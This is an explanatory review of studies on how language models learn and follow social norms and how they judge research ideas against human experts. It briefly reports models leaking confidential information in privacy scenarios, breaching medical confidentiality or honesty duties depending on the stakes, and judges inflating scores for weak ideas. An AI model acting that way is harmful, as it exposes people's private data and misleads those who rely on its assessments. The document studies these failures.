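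The learned-from-text view fits the evidence best, at least on what models know. It predicts that models learn the relevant facts from text and that further training helps them apply those facts, and both predictions have held up. It is less able to explain why a model that knows a car wash needs a car so often tells the user to walk there. Perhaps people have written a lot about walking short distances and almost nothing about remembering to bring the car, so models give the more familiar advice. That would also explain why writing down the task helps, but none of these studies examined the training text to check.

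## General social norms and the norms of a particular group

Some requirements of a situation are the same for everyone, such as needing to bring a car to a car wash, but whether a joke suits bad news depends on who is in the chat. General social norms, such as not shouting in church, hold across most of a country. A local norm belongs to one group, and newcomers have to infer it from how the members behave. Models predict country-wide norms extremely well but often break local ones, although the tests that found this also gave models different tasks for the two kinds of norm.

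### Predicting the average rating

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as crying, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview. This gave 555 scenarios. The participants, 555 Americans, each rated 50 of them from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for every scenario, and later asked three newer models to do the same.

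They scored people and models by mean absolute error, the average distance from the group's rating:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} |r_s - \bar{r}_s|$$

Here $r_s$ is one judge's rating of scenario $s$, and $\bar{r}_s$ is the average of people's ratings. A judge who rates half the scenarios one point above the average and the rest one point below it has an error of 1.

| | Error, rounded answers | Error, decimal answers | People beaten, rounded | People beaten, decimal |
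|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 99.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.76 | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 96.0% | 98.0% |

Participants could answer only in whole numbers, so the rounded figures are the fairer comparison.

GPT-4.5's largest error was on waving to a friend in one's own room, which it rated 3.02 and people rated 7.72. The three newer models all came within 1.2 points of people's rating. Other errors appeared in more than one model. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, against people's 6.43, and Claude Sonnet 4 was even further off. Claude also rated reading in class 5.74 points below people's rating. Strimling and colleagues suggest that for the church, people thought of hymns and scripture while the models thought of someone absorbed in a book. The same explanation would fit the classroom,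 since the phrase doesn't say what the person is reading and people would have assumed the most likely text for the place.

The comparison with people favours the models, because the researchers asked models for the average rating but asked people for their own. Suppose half the participants rate a behaviour 3 and the other half 7. The average is 5, so every participant has an error of 2, even those who know how opinion is divided. A model that answers 5 has no error, though no participant gave that rating. The researchers also averaged five answers from each model, which reduces chance variation, while each person rated a scenario only once.

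Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that people and models were given different tasks, but argue that a rating of appropriateness is less a personal preference than an estimate of a shared standard. This is reasonable for behaviour such as shouting in church, but weaker where Americans disagree. A fair comparison would ask people to predict the average rating too, as the paper recommends. Until someone does that, "better than nearly everyone" is too strong a claim, but the models' accuracy doesn't depend on the comparison. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in average ratings between scenarios, which is good evidence that knowledge of social norms can be learned from text.

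An average also hides differences between groups, and models already have trouble judging how norms differ between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) bases this finding on ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies.

### Group chats with an unstated norm

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tests models on local norms with 38 artificial group chats of 20 to 34 messages. In two or three of the messages, members follow a norm that nobody states. The last message invites a reply, which the model writes as a member of the group. One norm is to meet bad news with obvious sarcastic enthusiasm. Another is to respond with a practical step or a diagnostic question and no sympathy. Some groups answer yes-or-no questions with a bare "yes" or "no", and others never apologise for an obvious mistake.

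Each model answered every chat three times and succeeded on a chat if at least two replies followed the norm. The ordinary prompt asked only for the next message. Another prompt added that the conversation might contain a repeated local pattern or norm, without saying what it was. The table gives each model's percentage of successful chats.

| | Ordinary prompt | Told a norm might be present |
|---|---|---|
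| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8 | 84.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4 | 81.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9 | 36.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Average | 33.2 | 46.1 |

The hint added no information about the group that wasn't already in the chat, so missing information cannot explain why Claude Fable 5 failed half the time without the hint and less than a fifth of the time with it. Inability to write such replies doesn't explain it either, because models scored close to the maximum when Winiarek and colleagues, while developing the test, told them to find earlier messages like the last one and imitate the responses. A vaguer instruction to fit the group's tone, relationships and habits did not help (32.2% on average).

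The low scores fit the sceptics' prediction about small groups with unusual customs, but they are partly a result of how the researchers picked the chats. They showed the final message to Gemini 3 Pro Preview without the examples of the norm, and discarded the chat if its reply complied. This was sensible, since a model could otherwise pass without reading the rest of the chat. But it also means that the 33.2% figure doesn't estimate how often models misjudge ordinary groups, many of which want roughly what a polite assistant would write by default.

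The scores are also imprecise because there were only 38 chats. The 95% interval for Claude Fable 5 under the ordinary prompt runs from 32% to 63%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models under test, judged the replies and seems to have been strict. On a sample of 100 replies, it passed 29 and a human checker passed 38. The broad pattern was the same when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the replies instead. Winiarek and colleagues report no scores for people, so it is unclear how often a human newcomer would catch on after two or three examples.

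It is also unclear what should count as failure. A person might recognize that a group never comforts anyone and offer comfort anyway. The test counts this as a breach, so it measures willingness to conform as well as the ability to recognize a group's norms.

### Knowing, noticing and acting

A model that follows a norm has to know it, notice that it applies here, and act on it. The chance of all three is

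$$P(\text{follows}) = P(\text{knows}) \times P(\text{notices} \mid \text{knows}) \times P(\text{acts} \mid \text{knows, notices})$$

If the three figures are 95%, 50% and 90%, the model follows the norm about 43% of the time. If the prompt points out the norm, the middle figure rises to 100% and the same model follows it about 86% of the time. Two tests can therefore give very different impressions of one model if only one of them points out the norm.

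The rating task by Strimling and colleagues tests only knowledge, because each question names a behaviour and a place and asks how appropriate the behaviour is there. In the group chats, a model must get that knowledge from the conversation, recognise that it applies to the last message, and then write something it would not normally write.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *CONTEXTADAPT*, report much higher scores for professional norms. Their 107 scenarios concern honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. The same value can require different conduct in different fields. For example, a doctor may, in rare cases, withhold a truth that would seriously harm the patient, whereas a lawyer owes honesty first to the court. Across 12 models, the recommended action matched the professional rule 95.9% of the time on average, and the weakest model,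 Llama 3.1 8B, scored 90.8%.

The prompts state nearly all the context that matters. In one, the model is a financial adviser whose client asks directly whether retirement at 60 is on track, and the model is told that the honest answer is no. In another, a solicitor's client is unconscious in hospital on the day of a deadline, and the scenario describes the correct action as "uncontroversial and clearly protective of the client's position". A general instruction also told every model to consider the relevant facts and obligations, so there was little left for the models to notice themselves. In a separate set of scenarios, leaving the profession unnamed lowered the score only from 89.1% to 88.1%, but those prompts still included relationships and facts that a model could use to infer the profession.

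Varying the severity of the consequences lowered the models' accuracy much more. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote serious and minor versions of the same cases, with the professional rule requiring the same action in both. Llama 3.1 70B followed the medical duty of honesty every time when the consequences were serious, but only 8.8% of the time when they were minor. Gemma 3 27B did the opposite on medical confidentiality, following the duty in 92.5% of minor cases and 30.0% of serious ones. Both models disclosed more when more seemed to be at stake. They responded too much to the size of the possible harm, whereas the sceptics had expected wording to matter more.

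The reference answers came from professional codes, and no practitioner checked the answers. The three judges were also among the 12 models tested, though the average would have been above 93% with any one of them as the only judge.

Understanding a request sometimes requires noticing a norm. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone in a shared kitchen who asks for a mug when one is clean and two are dirty. If the person is about to have coffee, they want the clean one. If they are washing up after an event, they probably want a dirty one. Abrams and colleagues found that models chose inconsistently even between nearly identical scenes. People also disagreed. Depending on the norm, only 31% to 65% of their answers picked the expected object and nothing else, even after the researchers dropped the scenes where the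 expected object did not rank first.

### Asking for the norms first

If noticing norms is the weak point, asking a model to list the relevant ones before it answers should help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *NORMCRAFT* for questions with a cultural norm in the background. A request for advice on sunscreen, for instance, may also call for advice on suitable clothing. One model listed the norms that might apply, and Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, answered with that list in its prompt.

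On a benchmark called SafeWorld, Qwen3.5-4B alone mentioned at least one of the expected norms in 52.4% of its answers. This rose to 76.8% when it was given a list of norms from a larger model that Zhang and colleagues had trained for the purpose, and to 75.4% when the list came from a copy of itself without that training. The small model therefore already knew most of these norms but had not used them. Reasoning before answering raised the figure only to 57.6%, so asking specifically about norms accounted for most of the improvement, as writing down the task did for the car wash.

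This is the clearest case here of knowledge that a model has and doesn't use, though the measure overstates the method's benefit, because a model that has just read a list of norms is likely to mention one whether or not the user needs to hear it. On a second benchmark, CultureBank, the untrained copy's lists lowered the figure from 81.3% to 69.8%, partly because the researchers scored an answer as zero whenever the list was in the wrong format. Training the copy that writes the lists helped on CultureBank. On SafeWorld, however, two human raters saw no clear advantage for the trained copy over an untrained model that had three examples in its prompt (73% against 75%).

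The method also suits norms that people have written about. A model can list what people in a given country expect of visitors, but for the group chat it would have to build the list from the friends' messages.

### Advice on real dilemmas

Most people who want advice describe a problem and ask what to do, without mentioning norms. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,023 such problems from a Danish radio programme on which guests, usually three, advise listeners. In one, a man's wife wears headphones almost constantly, including on the sofa with the family and during films, and he wonders whether he may ask her to take them off. Models gave open-ended answers in Danish. Other models then split each answer into separate suggestions, marked each suggestion as advised or advised against, and matched them with the panel's suggestions.

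The score averages two measures. Let $A$ be the number of matched suggestions on which model and panel agree, $C$ the number on which they conflict, and $n_m$ and $n_p$ the number of suggestions each made. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{A}{A+C} + \frac{A}{n_m+n_p}\right)$$

Mistral Small did best with 0.568, and GPT-5 scored 0.521. These scores are better than they look, because a model that made the same eight suggestions as the panel would score only 0.75, the average of 1 for the first fraction and 8/16 for the second. Extra suggestions that the panel never raised also lower the score, however good they are, which may be why a small model with shorter answers came first.

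Kostiuk and colleagues report no score for a second panel of people, which might have overlapped with the first no more than the models did. The models also had less information than the guests. Annotators checked 300 of the written dilemmas against the broadcasts and found that 47 left out something that could have changed the advice. So the study doesn't overturn the results on predicted ratings, but it does show that a near-perfect estimate of what people approve of is little help in deciding what to tell the man on the sofa.

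### Habits that override what the group does

A model can notice a norm without following it. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) tested six models as newcomers to live group chats. Other models played the existing members, who followed a hidden norm and reacted when the newcomer broke it. This tests whether models can learn from disapproval, as Leibo and colleagues proposed.

Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did learn from the group. The more examples of the norm they had seen before their first breach, the fewer breaches they made afterwards (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). Four open models showed no such effect. After the group objected, Claude Opus 4.7 apologised, backed down or changed its tone within three turns in 84.3% of cases, and Mistral Medium 3.1 did so in 57.6%. This measure makes assistants look more responsive to the group than they are, since they tend to apologise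 anyway.

The chats also came with opposite norms, which revealed the models' own habits. The models followed the group's norm 99% of the time when members addressed one another informally and 64% of the time when members were formal. Formal address is easy to detect, so the models probably noticed it but still used first names out of habit. Similarly, a model may detect that the friends are joking and still produce a condolence.

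How the group shows its disapproval also affects whether models correct themselves. They did so after 80.4% of direct rebukes but only 61.4% of mocking imitations. One reason may be that models predict more open disapproval than people usually show. According to *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), models overestimate how often onlookers will step in when someone breaks a norm. When asked for the ideal response, they shift from gossip to telling the person off.

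*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) looks inside a model for the gap between knowing a norm and acting on it. Researchers could tell almost perfectly from the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B whether sharing a piece of information would break a privacy norm. The model still leaked confidential information in 24.1% of 270 scenarios. The model is small and fairly old, and, as Millière and Buckner warned, it may not use all the information researchers can find inside it.

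### Telling a norm from a personal habit

A newcomer also has to work out which behaviors are norms. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a small model join a debate about difficult exam questions. The other members shared their reasoning only with those who followed a secret rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Anyone else got "No response." The rules were deliberately arbitrary so that a model's training data would not help.

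A newcomer that simply remembered its last ten debates hardly ever picked up the rule, even when a Claude Sonnet model wrote its messages. It did much better when a separate step compared its messages with the members' and rewrote them to match. This again suggests that models need something to direct their attention to norms.

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced, and the newcomers copied those as well. In one case the rule was to include a certain symbol, but the model wrote that the rule also required three personal quirks: a triangle, the word "side" and the non-word "velmish". Models that followed the real norm better also copied more quirks.

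Copying everything is a decent strategy if copying has no downside and a newcomer can't tell which feature gains it admission. So the researchers added a downside by limiting replies to 200 words and giving members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. In earlier experiments that Wynn and colleagues cite, preschool children copied pointless actions less when copying had a downside. But the models mostly kept copying, and both their answers and their norm-following got worse. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the models that did the rewriting, both measures fell by more than half.

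No children or adults observed these debates, and "brimble" would puzzle them too. Real norms are usually easier to work out because, unlike an invented word, a habit such as joking about a lost job has an obvious purpose. A group with a long history could also train a model on the replies it has accepted. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) reports that people and experts preferred the output of models trained this way. But an accepted reply contains its author's quirks along with whatever made it acceptable. If all the friends joke about bad news and one of them also writes everything in lower case, a newcomer should copy only the joking. The messages may not show which habit is the norm until someone breaks it and the others react.

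## Judging ideas when there is no answer key

When a newcomer to a group chat breaks a norm, the other members usually react within minutes, but it may take years to learn whether a research idea is good, and nobody will find out if the idea is never tried. Someone therefore has to choose among ideas before any results exist. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that work with capable models has given the company's staff far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. By its account, people still have an advantage in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

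### Blind variation and selective retention

In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell described discovery as blind variation followed by selective retention. In his account, thinkers produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, then weed out the failures. If that is right, selection will always be necessary, and it becomes the bottleneck when a machine can produce ideas with almost no effort.

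Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, apply this theory to AI systems that do research. They use a definition from psychology:

$$\text{creativity} = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the same generator would produce the idea again, $u$ is how well the idea works when tested, and $v$ is how strongly existing knowledge suggested it would work. A useful idea scores low if most attempts would produce it or if its success was easy to predict.

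Xu and colleagues had five models propose methods for 12 tasks, such as planning a spacecraft's route, and varied how much of the task description the models saw. When the models saw less, their proposals were more diverse and less obvious. The best 1% of proposals also scored higher for creativity (0.530 against 0.462), though that difference is small compared with the uncertainty.

This doesn't refute the missing-information view, because the models still read the full description before writing the code for an idea. It suggests that information helps more after a model has come up with ideas than while it is coming up with them. For the group chat, a model might write more varied drafts before reading that the friends like jokes, but it would need their history to choose among the drafts.

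Early evidence suggested that models were better at producing research ideas than at judging them. In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto at Stanford had Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose and evaluate ideas for machine learning research. According to *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, a report on their study, the model's proposals were competitive with those of human experts, but its evaluations were less convincing.

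### Scientists rate hypotheses about their own work

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on a much larger scale. The University of Chicago team sent invitations to the scientists behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each preprint, one model extracted the puzzle the scientists had set out to solve but left out their hypotheses, and 26 models proposed hypotheses of their own.

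Each author then rated five of the models' hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. The researchers removed careless responses, which left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of the 6,749 scientists who took part.

Three LLM judges rated the same hypotheses with the same rubric. None reached a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists on any scale. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the judges placed almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the spread of their ratings by only 0.33 points. Showing them the scientist's own ideas helped slightly in most settings, so little of the disagreement arose because the judges didn't know who was asking.

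The judges also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (6.67 against 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash). The scientists rated only the models' hypotheses, so we can't tell from the study whether the judges were wrong about this.

The models had a similar weakness as generators. They rarely proposed a null hypothesis, which predicts that an expected effect is absent. The authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, but every model did so less often. Even where the authors had proposed one, none of the models did in 90.6% of cases. This is a problem for the claim that choosing is now the bottleneck, since no judge can pick a hypothesis that nobody has generated. (The authors may have had preliminary results that pointed to a null, which the models did not.)

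### A small model trained on scientists' preferences

Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model, which scores outputs by how much people are likely to prefer them. They started from Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, and used pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores the model gives two hypotheses, the predicted chance that the scientist prefers the first is

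$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the scientists' preferences as closely as possible. On new pairs, the biology version matched the scientist's preference 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability.

The trained models beat the strongest baselines by up to 27%, but those baselines scored each hypothesis separately. When an LLM judge gives two hypotheses nearly the same score, the scores are little help in telling which is better. When the researchers had the judges compare two hypotheses directly, accuracy rose to between 53% and 61%. The reward model trained on all fields reached 62% to 63% on novelty, only slightly more than the best direct comparison. But the direct comparisons were less stable, and changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

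The reward models also exceeded the 61% rate at which human reviewers of conference papers agreed with one another. But the scientists here judged short hypotheses about their own research, so the comparison is rough and doesn't show that the models predict a scientist's opinion better than a colleague would.

Still, a fairly small model learned regularities in scientists' taste that larger models, all from 2025, did not apply when prompted. This supports the learned-from-text view, but the model needed thousands of the scientists' verdicts to learn from, and published papers contain few of them.

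### Judging an idea apart from its setting

Scientists' taste may be unusually hard for models to match because it takes years to acquire. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of more ordinary ideas in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*. In their main comparison, 293 people wrote 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. Three trained people and six models, mostly small and cheap, rated how creative each idea was. The models' average ratings correlated with the trained raters' at 0.50. This is higher than the 0.35 in the Chicago study, but Lyu and colleagues averaged several raters, which removes some of the noise in individual opinions.

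They had also asked the models how important 26 standards were for judging creativity, all of which people had used in earlier research. As a group, the models rated 17 as important. They gave the most weight to novelty and little weight to standards about an idea's social and commercial setting, such as brand and fashionability. The two models with the broadest standards agreed most closely with people, but six models are too few to show that breadth was the reason.

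Another experiment, with 1,195 participants, used 15 products from Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. Adding information about a product's setting changed people's ratings significantly but left the models' ratings largely unchanged.

The models may have been right to ignore the brand, since a famous brand doesn't make a kettle more inventive and some people would want a judge to disregard it. But ignoring the setting would be a serious fault when judging fit, which by definition depends on it.

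### Choosing between safety proposals

Some research questions have neither a quick test nor an agreed standard. In AI safety, for example, researchers have to forecast how future systems might misbehave. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. For each proposal, four of them gave scores alone, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores.

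Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher felt strongly confident about after a discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs that a researcher with this confidence had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

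Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60% of the labels. Every other model scored close to chance, including some that do very well on other tasks. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 may be only slightly better than chance.

Many of the errors arose because the models often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, which the rubric told them not to do. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. As with the distance to the car wash, the models seem to have given a prominent detail in the prompt too much weight relative to what mattered more.

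Some readers objected that the comparison was unfair because the researchers could discuss their scores and the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their scores. He also argued that reasoning models can use their working notes to reconsider, and Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Other readers doubted that either side had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

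The way the proposals were chosen may also have made the test harder for models. Opus 4.6 had filtered them over several rounds and kept the ones it rated best, so the remaining proposals may differ mainly in ways that a similar model doesn't notice.

### Choosing experiments and seeing the results

Models look much better when they can try out their choices. In October, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested them on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting text to train a model on. The model describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent runs it. The model then reads the results and decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best expert attempt on each task was the standard.

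Their main measure is

$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

where $C(s)$ is the computing time needed to reach a score $s$. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, then $m$ is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, so it needed less than half the expert's computing time. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37 because results varied greatly from task to task, but all of it lies above 1. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

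The experts were still better at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

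Anthropic tested whether models could choose the next step in a working session, a task between picking a proposal and running a whole project. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had gone in an unproductive direction. Models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggested step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and the later Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

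These moments favour the models because the person had chosen badly in all of them. On 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview won at those two rates, it would beat people overall only if the person had chosen badly in more than 68% of all moments ($30/44$). Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess where they would have led.

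### Why the results differ

| | What the model chooses | What counts as right | Sees results of its choices | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | One of two proposals | Researchers' preference | No | 60%, people 77% |
| Anthropic | The next step | Verdict of a model that knows the ending | No | Wins 64% where people chose badly |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | A series of experiments | Measured score | Yes | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert |

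One possible explanation is feedback. Someone who picks the better of two ideas 60% of the time will be wrong 40% of the time if they have to commit to their first choice, but with one extra test they can try both and keep the better one. A model can therefore do well in a long project without judging each idea well beforehand, if it learns quickly from its mistakes.

To check how much their results depended on feedback, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring rule on four tasks. Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The models built their own tests, so they still had some feedback.

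But models also have some ability to predict results, so feedback during the project can't be the whole explanation. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description and the earlier results in the same project. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. There are no figures for people on this task.

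Models can also learn from feedback before they have to choose. Xu and colleagues trained a selector on 40,733 proposals that they had already tested, using

$$L = \sum_{i \in \text{top}} \; \sum_{j \in \text{rest}} \log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right)$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the selector's scores for a proposal among the best 5% and for one of the others. Apart from an adjustment for the size of the rating gap, the Chicago reward model uses the same formula. The difference is in the labels, which come from test results here and from scientists' opinions there.

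When the selector discarded half of a new set of proposals, it kept 82% of the most useful 5%, while discarding at random would keep 50%. Prompted LLM judges kept fewer, and seeing four similar proposals with their results didn't help them significantly, apparently because so few results were too little to learn from. The new proposals were for the same 12 tasks, though, so the selector may have learned what works on those tasks but not how to recognize good ideas in general.

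The kind of choice also differs. The safety researchers had to consider whether a problem was worth solving, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn fixed the problem in advance. Anthropic also reports that Claude's largest remaining gaps are in choosing goals. No study has yet varied the kind of choice while keeping the feedback the same, so these two explanations are hard to separate. Carrying out some of the safety proposals would help by showing whether the models' choices or the researchers' led to better results.

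Unreliable human labels are a weaker explanation than they seem. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that each researcher recognises it with probability $q$, and that their mistakes are independent. Two researchers then agree with probability

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Agreement of 77% implies that each researcher is right with probability $q$ of about 87%. A model that is right with probability $m$ will match a researcher's label with probability $mq + (1-m)(1-q)$, so a score of 60% implies that Fable 5 is right about 64% of the time. Allowing for random mistakes in the labels widens the gap between the researchers and the model from 17 points to 23.

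### When experts agree and are wrong

That calculation fails if the researchers make the same mistakes, because they would then agree without being right. It also assumes that one proposal is better, which may not be true. Baig and colleagues analyzed the discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to someone misreading a proposal and 21% to researchers giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. No experiment would show which weighting is correct.

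Bao and colleagues found that scientists rated hypotheses resembling their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, and were more willing to pursue them. Their willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended much more on its probability than on its novelty (coefficients of 0.31 and 0.12). Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to pursue the models' hypotheses, even when both groups rated them equally highly. All the scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their answers. A reward model trained on such ratings will learn the preference for familiar ideas along with whatever insight the ratings contain.

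A model that disagrees with experts might therefore be right, but some of the models' errors can be identified without relying on the experts' opinion. In the safety test, the order of the proposals shifted the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. This position bias makes a judge unreliable even if the experts are wrong.

Test results are a better standard than agreement where they exist, but they cover a narrower question. The selector trained by Xu and colleagues learned which methods score well on a task, but it had no data on whether the task was worth doing. Researchers still have little besides one another's judgment for deciding that.

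The objection that experts may be wrong applies much less to the group chat. A hypothesis can be true even if every expert rejects it, but a joke that all the friends find hurtful doesn't fit, and no later experiment could prove them wrong.
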